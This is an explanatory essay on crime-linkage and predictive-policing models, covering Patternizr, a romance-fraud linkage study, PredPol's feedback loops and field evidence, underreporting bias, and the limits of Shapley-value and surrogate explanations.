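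This is useful evidence that the program doesn't single out one group, but the random pairs come from the same police records, so if the records contain too many suspects of one race, the random pairs will too. The test also counts all high-scoring pairs together, whether the links are right or wrong. If Black suspects appeared in 40% of both the high-scoring pairs and the random ones, the program would pass even if its links were wrong twice as often for Black suspects as for white ones.

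### Links across precincts

Investigators have traditionally found series of linked crimes by reading a new report and trying to remember similar ones. They concentrate on recent crimes in their own precinct, one of 77 in New York. Route Fifty's *NYPD's machine-learning software spots crime patterns* notes that ordinary computer searches are often limited to one precinct as well. If a burglar works in two precincts, each precinct's analyst may therefore see only part of the series.

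In one case, a shoplifter stealing power drills from a store injured an employee with a hypodermic needle. An analyst ran the report through Patternizr, which returned a robbery in a distant precinct where someone stealing a drill had threatened an employee with a needle. Investigators grouped the two crimes with two other thefts, and police arrested a man who pleaded guilty to larceny and felony assault. A single analyst was unlikely to have read both reports, but the resemblance was easy to see once Patternizr had matched them.

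In the first half of 2018, analysts and officers ran about 400 reports a week through the program, roughly 30% of the city's burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies. The analysts used it to create more than 90 preliminary series a week. Chohlas-Wood and Levine don't report how many of these the specialist units later approved or how many led to arrests, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### The romance-fraud study

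Romance fraudsters pretend to love someone to get money. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (Judd, Tansell and colleagues, 2025) tried to link such frauds using reports by 361 British victims. Most of these frauds happen online, so the model could not use distance and time, two of the most useful features for linking burglaries.

Researchers read the reports and noted which of 400 features each one contained, such as whether the suspect sent photographs. They dropped features that never varied or had too many gaps, which left 51. For each pair of cases, a feature scores 1 if the cases match on it and 0 if they don't, so two cases that both lack an unusual feature score the same as two that both have it. They also filled gaps with estimates. The suspect's gender was missing in 37.5% of cases, yet by Shapley values, one measure of influence, the suspect being male was one of the two most important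 features in the final model.

Police had solved 61 of the cases, which involved 17 suspects and make 61 × 60 ÷ 2 = 1,830 pairs. The researchers used 80% of these pairs for training and 20% for testing. They compared 12 methods and chose a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates linked pairs from unlinked ones. Because links were rare, they added artificial examples of linked pairs to the training data. They judged that the method fitted the UK police covenant on AI, which calls for explainable and transparent tools. The test gave these results:

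| | Same suspect | Different suspects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 190 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 158 | 161 |
| Total | 18 | 348 | 366 |

The study's text reports 158 false links, but its table shows 190. The 158 figure is the number of unlinked pairs that the model correctly did not flag.

The model found 15 of the 18 links, a sensitivity of 83%. Judd and colleagues emphasize this figure because they consider a missed link worse than a false one. But the model flagged 56% of all pairs to find those links. Its precision, the share of flagged pairs that were linked, was 7.3%, compared with 4.9% among all pairs. Flagging the same number of pairs at random would have found about ten links.

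The chance of finding 15 by luck would be between 1% and 2%. However, the researchers tried many settings for each method and kept those with the highest sensitivity on the test pairs. They also used the test results to set the cutoff. After so many attempts, a result that good is much less surprising, and they had no unused records left to check it on.

The model's AUC of 0.4955 supports this doubt, since guessing would give about 0.5. The model did somewhat better than guessing at the chosen cutoff, so it must have done worse at some others. None of the 12 methods had an AUC above 0.59.

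The model ranked pairs no better than chance, even though the way the researchers split the data should have made the test easier. They assigned pairs to training or testing at random, but each case belongs to 60 pairs, so almost every case appears in both sets. Suppose one man defrauded Anna, Beth and Carol. The training data might include the pairs Anna–Beth and Beth–Carol, and the test data might include Anna–Carol. The model isn't given names, but it can learn the man's habits from the first two pairs and recognize them in the third. Police would want to use it on new fraudsters, whose habits it hasn't learned, so a random split of pairs tends to overstate how well a model will work in practice.

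By the researchers' cost estimates, the chosen model is also worse than the simplest one they tested, a regression whose only feature was overall similarity. The regression found only five correct links and made 43 false ones. The chosen model made 147 more false links, which would cost about £153,000 to investigate at the researchers' figure of £1,040 each. They estimate that it would prevent £11,830 of fraud by identifying seven more suspects than the regression, although their counts, ten and five, give a difference of five.

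### Holding out whole series

Zhan and colleagues avoided the problem of shared cases by keeping each series of crimes entirely in either the training data or the test data. Their records came from the UK's National Crime Agency and covered serious sexual offenses, mostly committed by strangers. Their neural network reduces each crime's yes-or-no features to eight numbers and learns to give similar numbers to crimes by the same offender. The best version had an AUC of 0.84 on the test data.

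The researchers then tested the model on 1,165 solved crimes from 2021 to 2025, after the training period. These crimes make 678,030 pairs, of which only 68 were true links. The version that had done best before had an AUC of 0.66. It found 29 of the true links but wrongly flagged 97,013 other pairs, so about one flag in 3,300 was right. Picking pairs at random would find about one true link in every 10,000 pairs. Another version found 53 links but flagged nearly 400,000 pairs. The researchers suggest that offenders' behavior changed after the pandemic and that police would have to retrain such a model regularly.

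The agency's analysts look for matches to one crime at a time rather than reading all 97,000 pairs. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how six of them used a linkage tool called LATIS. For each crime, the tool showed the 20 highest-ranked matches and how much each of five features, such as distance and similarity of method, had contributed to the score. The analysts looked most often at the case numbers, which they used to pull up the full records. They also noticed that one of the tool's charts displayed incorrect data. Every list contained at least one true link by design, but the paper doesn't report how often the analysts found one.

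### Links that nobody has found

All these models learn from links that police have already made, and solved series may be easier to recognize than unsolved ones. A burglar who does the same strange thing every time is more likely to get caught, which adds his crimes to the training data, while one who varies his methods may never appear in the data as a serial offender.

DNA offers a partial check, because it can link crimes even when nobody knows whose DNA it is. Woodhams and colleagues (2019) examined 3,364 sexual offenses from five countries. Similarity in behavior separated linked from unlinked pairs with an AUC of 0.86 when the offenders had been convicted, and 0.79 for unsolved series linked by DNA. The gap is in the expected direction, but its size is uncertain because the second group contained only 92 crimes.

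Patternizr's training data also treats every pair of crimes that police haven't linked as unlinked. If one man robbed a store in Queens and another in the Bronx and nobody connected the two, the forest is trained to treat similar pairs as unrelated. If the program ranks that pair highly in a test, its correct answer is counted as a mistake. For this reason, Chohlas-Wood and Levine think their results probably understate how well Patternizr works. The results could also overstate it, because the test series are ones that investigators found from memory, often within a single precinct, and there is no way to tell from police records which effect is larger.

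Retraining could make this worse. Analysts now use Patternizr to find series, so a new version trained on recent series would learn partly from links that the old version suggested. Related crimes that the old version ranked too low for anyone to read would still count as unlinked.

Unsolved crimes have no labels to test a model's links against. Judd and colleagues applied their model to the 300 unsolved romance frauds, and it linked 17,729 of the 44,850 possible pairs. A second program then sorted the linked victims into groups, one per suspect, and produced 3, 84 or 143 suspects depending on one setting. The researchers chose the setting that gave 84 because it brought the ratio of suspects to victims close to the ratio in the solved cases. They later describe this similarity as reassuring, although they had chosen the setting to produce it.

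## Why police records cannot fully check predictions drawn from them

A held-out test scores a model against the same kind of police records it was trained on. Suppose East and West are two districts with 100 burglaries a month each, but victims report 60 of them in East and 30 in West. A model trained on these reports will forecast 60 and 30. If people keep reporting at the same rates, next month's records will match the forecast almost exactly. A model that forecast the true numbers, 100 and 100, would do much worse in the test. The training records and the test records both leave out unreported burglaries, so comparing them can't reveal how many are missing.

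### How crimes get into the records

Victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers on the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Police learn of the rest from sources such as alarm systems and other officials. These shares vary by type of crime. A burglary victim often has a reason to call, such as an insurance claim, but the two people in a drug sale don't, so records of drug crime mostly show where officers looked.

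Police records omit many of the crimes that victims describe in surveys. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites the US national victim survey for 2018, in which police heard about 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

The share of crimes missing from police records varies, so a ranking of neighborhoods based on those records can be wrong. Older victims report more often than younger ones, and injured victims more often than uninjured ones. Research cited in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) found that people also report more if they see the police as fair, and that this matters more than whether they see the police as effective. In Milwaukee, residents reported far fewer crimes,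 especially in Black neighborhoods, after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. In a model's training data, that decline in reporting would look like a drop in crime.

A reform that makes people trust the police may raise recorded crime even if actual crime stays the same. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, tracks actual and reported crime separately for this reason, but police forecasting models have only the reported figure.

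### The feedback loop

Crimes that patrols find cause a further problem, because forecasts influence where patrols go. In an invented example, two districts, North and South, each have 100 drug offenses a month. The police have ten patrols, and each finds 2% of the offenses in its district. Six patrols start in North and four in South, and every month the department moves one more patrol to the district with more recorded crime.

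| Month | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Offenses found in North | Offenses found in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

By the fifth month, all recorded drug crime is in North, although each district still has 100 offenses. A model that flags only North would get a perfect score on that month's records.

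The loop is weaker if the department divides its patrols in proportion to recorded crime. North would then keep six patrols and 60% of the recorded offenses indefinitely, so the gap would persist without growing. A critic quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that earthquake research, the source of PredPol's formula, doesn't have this problem, because seismographs are everywhere and detect a quake wherever it happens.

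In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac looked for this kind of distortion in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about their drug use, so it can be estimated without police data. They applied the survey's results to a computer-generated population that resembled Oakland's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly nonwhite and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

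Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. To test for feedback, they reran the algorithm, adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever it sent police. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already flagged.

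PredPol has said that it doesn't use arrests or drug offenses. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest, and that any records with uneven coverage would cause the same problem. Lum also answers the objection that the estimates place drug use at people's homes, noting that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes.

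The health survey doesn't measure the other third or so of the incidents, mainly dealing, which may really be concentrated on certain streets. That concentration is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference. The 20% increase is weaker evidence, because Lum and Isaac assumed it rather than measured it. It shows what would happen if extra patrols found more crime, but not how much more they find.

### The urn model and its correction

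Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled the loop mathematically as an urn of colored balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same color.

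When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting mix. An urn that begins with six red and four black balls will end up 60% red on average, though a single run could easily end at 45% or 75%. Running the process longer doesn't correct the share to reflect the equal crime. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the officer eventually goes to B every time. Each visit to B adds slightly more balls on average, which leads to more visits and still more balls.

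The correction discards some of the crimes that officers find. If police visit A on 90% of days and B on 10%, the program discards 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to either district, then over 1,000 days they would find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The program would keep 9 from each, which correctly shows that the districts have equal crime rates. Because the method only filters the input, a police department could use it even with software whose workings are secret.

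Ensign and colleagues also included crimes reported by residents, which enter the records no matter where officers are. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates for the two Oakland areas with the most drug incidents, which implied that 57% of patrols should go to the busier area. With only the crimes that officers found, the simulation sent 100% of patrols there. If reported and found crimes count equally, their formula gives about 60%, close to the right share. However, when they simulated PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. The correction brought the forecasts back to around the right share, with a lot of variation.

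These results depend on residents reporting crime at the same rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is uneven in practice and that their correction might fail as a result.

### Uneven reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tested a model that used only victims' reports, as PredPol says its software does. They relied on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, where the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey and deleted the crimes that victims wouldn't have reported. They trained a self-exciting model on the rest, and each day it flagged 50 of the city's one-kilometer squares, about 6% of its area. These are the results for two districts:

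| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims in six months | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who reported the crime | 13% | 28% |
| Residents who reported a crime | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Predicted hot spots, compared with the true number | 20% | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city, but the model found only a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. The simulation had no patrols and therefore no feedback, so uneven reporting was enough to cause the error. A square in the Rafael Uribe Uribe district needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A simple moving average of past reports made similar mistakes.

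The errors didn't consistently favor rich or poor districts. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest in Bogotá, while the districts with too many flags ranged from middle class to poor.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, to correct for unreported crime, brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the truth, but the model often flagged the wrong squares. For example, two squares might each have ten crimes in a district where victims report 20%. By chance, police might hear of one crime in the first square and three in the second. Dividing by 20% gives estimates of 5 and 15. The total of 20 is right, but the second square looks three times as dangerous as the first. To fix this, police would need a reporting rate for every square, which would take hundreds of surveys. Most surveys also record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

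*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, which groups areas with similar crime records and looks for any whose reporting differs from the rest of their group. The paper stresses that this difference doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records. Because the method forms the groups from police records alone, it could miss a reporting gap shared by a whole group.

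### Predictive and hot-spot policing in Baltimore

If police departments stopped using predictive software, many would go back to maps of recent crime, which rely on the same records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with two density maps of past crime in Baltimore. One map used only the previous month's crimes, which is closest to ordinary hot-spot policing, and the other used a year or more, to match PredPol's data.

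The simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019. Each day it assigned officers to neighborhoods, calculated which of that day's real recorded crimes they would find, and added those to the data for the next forecast. The researchers tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and forecasts made with or without public reports, which covered 40% of crimes.

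On average over the 300 days, police found the largest share of crimes with PredPol in seven of the eight settings. The gap between Black and White neighborhoods was also smallest with PredPol in five settings when measured by their average share of officers, and in six when measured by officers relative to crime. PredPol spread officers most evenly among individual neighborhoods in six settings. The one-month map was the least even in all eight and the least accurate in six. The one-year map had the largest racial gap in most settings.

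But inequality grew more often under PredPol. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each gap widened during the simulation:

| | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between individual neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The gaps also widened fastest under PredPol by most measures, although the racial gap in officers' share changed fastest under the one-month map in five settings. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear over a longer period, as Semsar and colleagues warn.

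The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the researchers included. PredPol increasingly assigned officers to Black neighborhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but in most settings it shifted them toward White neighborhoods when the data covered all crimes. In the simulations with all crimes, the places that most often had too many officers for their share of crime were mostly White, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most simulations, so a shift toward White ones could narrow the racial gap at first and widen it again later. Oakland's result therefore may not hold for other cities or types of crime.

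Several assumptions weaken the comparison between methods. It treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes and assumes the same reporting rate in every neighborhood, which rules out the problem in the Bogotá study. It also assumes that patrols never deter anyone, and that one officer finds half the crimes in a neighborhood of any size while a second finds only another quarter. This last assumption favors any method that spreads officers out, which may partly explain why PredPol was both the most even and the most accurate.

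### PredPol's forecasts in use

Outside researchers had little access to PredPol's forecasts until journalists found millions of them on an unsecured server. In 2021 The Markup analyzed 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American police and sheriff's departments and compared the flagged areas with census data. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most heavily flagged areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. The proportion of Black residents was higher in 25 jurisdictions, and the proportion of Latino residents was higher in 21. In 27 jurisdictions, the most flagged areas also had more low-income households. The correlation between the number of flags and the Black share of the population was usually weak, with a median of 0.16.

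PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called The Markup's data erroneous and incomplete, partly because it contained test reports from after some departments had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed forecasts from outside the dates each department confirmed. MacDonald also said that any areas flagged more often were flagged because people there reported more crime. That may be true, but neither his explanation nor The Markup's data shows whether those areas had more crime, more willingness to report it, or both.

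MacDonald said PredPol tells police not to include drug offenses, because officers have too much discretion over them. But The Markup found nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts for Piscataway, New Jersey, so the Oakland simulation was closer to actual use than PredPol's objection suggests.

The 2021 analysis couldn't test whether the forecasts were right because almost no department would provide records of when officers had visited the flagged places. Plainfield, New Jersey, was an exception. Its police had bought the software but said they almost never used it to direct patrols, so the city was a good place to test the forecasts without patrols influencing the results.

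For The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023), reporters took 23,760 forecasts from February to December 2018 and removed the 129 where an officer had visited the predicted area during the shift. They then checked whether a crime of the predicted type had been recorded in each area during the shift, after enlarging the areas from about 500 feet to 600 feet on each side to make a match more likely. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 forecasts matched a crime, according to the accompanying story, *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023). The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

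These rates are very low partly because the software made so many forecasts. It issued 80 a day in a city where police recorded about one crime a day of the types it covered. Even if each crime had matched exactly one forecast, only about 1.4% of the forecasts would have been right. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that were correctly forecast, which was 34 of 336, or 10%.

Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a randomly chosen box would have had a recorded robbery or aggravated assault in about 0.05% of 12-hour shifts. The software did roughly ten times better than that, and about twice as well as chance for burglary. The Markup's conclusion that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map therefore seems about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. However, a simple count of past crimes would also beat chance, and The Markup didn't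 test one.

The reports from Plainfield also don't show whether an officer found each crime or a member of the public reported it. Without that information, a department couldn't apply the correction by Ensign and colleagues, which discards only crimes that officers found.

PredPol, by then called Geolitica, didn't respond to the 2023 findings and was planning to close at the end of that year. SoundThinking hired PredPol's engineers but said it hadn't bought the forecasting code. In 2021, 11 of the 13 police departments that answered The Markup's questions no longer used the software. A spokesman in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said it only gave police information they already had, such as that a local shopping plaza had a shoplifting problem.

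### The Los Angeles trial

The strongest evidence in PredPol's favor comes from a randomized trial by Mohler and colleagues, a team that included founders of the company. It ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a police analyst separately chose 20 boxes each, and officers received one of the two maps at random (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*). Officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made their map, and they were free to visit the boxes whenever they had time.

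At average patrol levels, reported burglary, car theft and theft from cars fell by a statistically significant 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5%, which wasn't significant, with the analysts' maps. The difference between the two drops was too uncertain to prove that the algorithm was better, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to program evaluations, wrongly describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' maps. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* puts the effect at 4.3 fewer crimes a week.

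Brantingham and colleagues also found that the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested were about the same on algorithm days and analyst days. Inside the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same for both methods in two divisions. In the third, Foothill, they were lower with the algorithm (8.5%) than with the analysts (14.9%).

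This is good evidence that the software didn't make arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did, but it doesn't show that either was unbiased, because both relied on police data. A distortion in the records could affect both maps, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The researchers say they can't tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches. They limit their conclusion to reported property crime and are pessimistic about using such software for drug crime or arrests.

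Trials of other forecasting methods have had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant reduction in crime. They also cite one in Pittsburgh that reported a drop in serious violence of 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-term ones. The Pittsburgh police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, so the drop probably came from deterrence.

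### Telling deterrence from error

If an officer patrols a flagged area and nobody reports a crime, the patrol may have deterred a burglar, or there may have been no burglar to deter. The police records are the same in both cases, so a company can count the result as a success and a critic can count it as a false alarm. If patrols do prevent crime, the records will show less of it in that area, and a model updated with those records may send officers elsewhere even though the patrols were working.

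The Markup avoided this problem by counting only boxes that police hadn't visited. That was reasonable in Plainfield, where officers weren't following the maps. In a city where officers do follow the maps, the boxes they skip may be the ones they consider safe, which would make the software look less accurate than it is.

A trial can solve the problem by choosing at random which flagged boxes to patrol. Suppose the software flags 40 boxes a day, and a random draw sends officers to 20 of them. These invented figures show the number of burglaries per 100 boxes per day:

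| | Forecasts right, patrols deter | Forecasts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, patrolled | 1 | 1 |
| Flagged, not patrolled | 4 | 1 |
| Not flagged, not patrolled | 1 | 1 |

The patrolled boxes look the same in both columns, so researchers can tell whether the forecasts were right only from the flagged boxes without patrols. The Los Angeles trial had similar boxes, because on analyst days the algorithm also produced a map that officers never saw. Researchers could count the crimes in the boxes on that map, although officers might still have visited some by chance or because the analyst had chosen them too.

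A large effect like the one in the table would be clear within weeks. If patrols prevented only one burglary in four, cutting the rate from 4 to 3, the trial would need about nine months to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Ratcliffe (2020), reporting on a randomized trial in Philadelphia, also notes that crime is hard to estimate and prevent in such small areas.

Researchers would also have to keep separate counts of the burglaries victims reported and the crimes officers found, since patrols can lower the first number while raising the second. They should check the surrounding blocks too, in case burglars moved there. If seeing more police makes residents more willing to call them, reported burglaries could rise in the patrolled boxes even as actual burglaries fall. To rule that out, the researchers would have to survey residents of both groups of boxes about crimes they hadn't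 reported.

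## Why a model's reasoning is hard to trace, and what explanation methods recover

When police records can't show whether a forecast is right, an analyst can still ask what it was based on. Three break-ins on a block last week would be a good reason to flag that block, but its distance from a car wash would be a poor one. The analyst can see which reason was used if the model is a short formula, but may be unable to tell if the model is large, even with the code and all the data.

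### Five hundred trees

*Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) uses 500 boosted trees to forecast next month's crime in Hull, England. Each tree sorts areas using up to five yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether an area had more than 12 crimes last month. Five questions can lead to 2⁵ = 32 end points, each holding a small number, so the model can have up to 16,000 end points. To make one forecast, the program answers up to 2,500 questions about an area, reaches one end point in each tree, and adds up the 500 numbers. The total is the logarithm of the expected number of crimes, so an end point of 0.02 raises the forecast by about 2%.

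A person could do this sum by hand and get the model's forecast, but would learn little about the reasons for it. Last month's crime count might appear in hundreds of the trees, with different cutoffs and alongside different questions, raising the total in some and lowering it in others. Individual trees are also hard to interpret, because each new tree mainly corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

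Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that a company keeps secret. COMPAS, a score that American courts and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. The Hull model would be too complicated to understand even if it were published.

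Researchers can underestimate this problem. When Judd and colleagues compared methods for linking romance frauds, they rated how explainable each one was. XGBoost, the program behind the Hull model, adds up many trees, but they write that it "results in a single decision tree" and give it their highest rating, "adequate". Their settings list 300 rounds of training, each of which adds a tree up to six questions deep, so their model could have 19,200 end points. Random forests get the same rating, partly because a single tree is easy to read. Regression with a penalty, which produces one weight per feature, gets only "moderate". These ratings are therefore a poor guide to what a police analyst could follow.

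The chosen method, a support vector machine, was "limited" on its own and "moderate" with Shapley values added. Shapley values are a type of post-hoc explanation, in which a second method explains a model's output after training.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one forecast and the model's average forecast. The credit for feature *i* is

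φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! ÷ p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features other than *i*. |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the features in S come before *i* when all the features are added one at a time in random order. v(S) is the model's average forecast when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that forecast when *i* is added.

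The formula has a strong mathematical justification. According to *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), it is the only additive way to divide credit that has four properties:

- The credits add up to the whole amount.
- A feature that never changes anything gets zero.
- Two features that always contribute equally get equal credit.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its credits are the sums of theirs.

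The invented robbery figures from earlier make a simple example. The chance of a robbery in a cell was 12% with both a bar and a bus stop nearby, 3% with only a bar, and 2% without a bar, whether or not there was a bus stop. The four groups were the same size, so the average was 4.75%. Knowing only that there is a bar gives 7.5%, and knowing only that there is a bus stop gives 7%. For a cell with both, the credits in percentage points are:

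| | Bar | Bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bar joins first | 7.5 − 4.75 = 2.75 | 12 − 7.5 = 4.5 |
| Bus stop joins first | 12 − 7 = 5 | 7 − 4.75 = 2.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The two credits add up to 7.25 points, the gap between 12% and 4.75%.

For a cell with a bus stop and no bar, the model forecasts 2%, and the same calculation gives the bus stop a Shapley value of +1.1 points. But in this model, a bus stop makes no difference where there is no bar. The bus stop gets credit because the formula also counts how much it would raise the forecast if we didn't know whether the cell had a bar. A city official reading the explanation could easily conclude that moving the stop would lower the forecast, but the forecast would stay at 2%.

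With 30 features, there are more than a billion sets. Calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). This means nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of sets, or use shortcuts that work only for certain models, such as decision trees.

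### Correlated features

Features in crime data overlap heavily. The Hull model uses the crime counts from one, two and three months earlier as well as three-month and six-month averages, and a high-crime area scores high on all of them. This makes it unclear which feature drove a prediction.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that last month's count equals the six-month average in every area. Model A uses only last month's count and Model B uses the mean of the two, so their forecasts are identical. For one area, both forecast 10 crimes against a city average of 4, which leaves a difference of 6 to divide between the two features.

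To calculate v(S), a program has to fill in the features that are missing from S. It can draw them from the whole city, ignoring the correlation, or it can use values that occur together with the known ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP, a popular program for tree models, offers both options. A third method, asymmetric Shapley values, also lets the analyst decide which feature joins first, perhaps because one is thought to cause the other. The results are:

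| | Model A: last month / six months | Model B: last month / six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the correlation | 6 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Respect the correlation | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Respect it, six-month average first | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 |

All of these are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The top row describes what each formula does with its inputs, but to calculate it, the program has to run the formula on areas that don't exist, such as one with 30 crimes last month and a six-month average of 2. The middle row describes what each feature reveals about the forecast, so it gives half the credit to a feature that Model A never uses. An officer who reads that the six-month average "contributed three crimes" can't tell which of these measures the figure comes from.

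Real features are rarely identical, but correlated features cause a milder form of the same problem. Ordinary Shapley values may fail to distinguish heavily correlated features, according to *Beyond Shapley* (2026). In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), the three methods divide the credit differently for a single formula with correlated inputs. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that even in a simple linear model, correlation makes a feature's credit depend on the values of other features.

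The ranking also depends on which features the researchers included. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two studies that applied Shapley values to boosted trees to explain crime levels. In one, the top predictors were the shares of non-local residents and of people aged 25 to 44. In the other, they included the number of retail stores, population and the density of places such as shops and offices. The studies used different data, so each ranking may accurately describe its model, but neither lists the causes of crime. Liu and Yu hope that such rankings can suggest relationships for researchers to test with methods designed to find causes, which is reasonable if researchers carry out those tests.

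### Surrogate models

Another approach is to build a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the opaque one. A program changes the inputs many times, records the opaque model's outputs, and fits them with a short formula that an analyst can read. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the opaque model's. High fidelity doesn't imply accuracy, because a surrogate can closely match a model whose predictions are wrong.

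Rudin objects that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. If a surrogate matched the opaque model in every case, nobody would need the opaque model. A surrogate that agrees with the opaque model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the rest, and a person reading an explanation doesn't know whether it is one of the wrong ones.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs by using different variables. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. The race term in a linear formula can therefore pick up nonlinear effects of age and criminal history, even if COMPAS never uses race as an input.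 Whether the scores are fair is a separate question, since a score that doesn't use race can still be higher on average for one group.

### The Hull study

Mohammadi and Aslansefat used a surrogate to explain their crime model, and they tested the explanation more thoroughly than most studies do. They divided Hull into 168 small census areas and counted the recorded crimes in each area by month. The 30 predictors cover past crime, the season, census data such as housing and health, and map data on the surroundings. The model also received each area's coordinates. They trained it on data up to June 2025, validated it on the rest of that year, and tested it on months from January 2026.

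The model's R² was 0.895, meaning its forecasts accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the monthly counts. The forecasts were off by 4.83 crimes on average. Much of the variation is probably between areas that always have a lot of crime and areas that always have little, so averaging each area's past months might have done nearly as well. The researchers didn't include such an average among the ten models they tried.

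Four of the ten models came within 0.006 of each other in R². Three were versions of boosted trees, and the fourth was a Gaussian process, which uses no trees and bases each forecast on past cases with similar features. The researchers chose XGBoost partly because they were also explaining XGBoost models of house prices in Seattle and ride-hailing in Chicago. That is a sensible reason for a study of explanation methods, but it is unrelated to crime in Hull. If they had chosen the Gaussian process, they would have explained a different model with practically the same accuracy.

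Even the XGBoost model was about as accurate without the coordinates (R² = 0.8957) as with them (R² = 0.8952). Only the version with coordinates can respond directly to an area's location, so a statement that the model relies on coordinates could be true of one version and false of the other. The test scores are too close to justify choosing between them. The researchers cite earlier work in which correlated inputs made explanations vary widely between equally accurate models.

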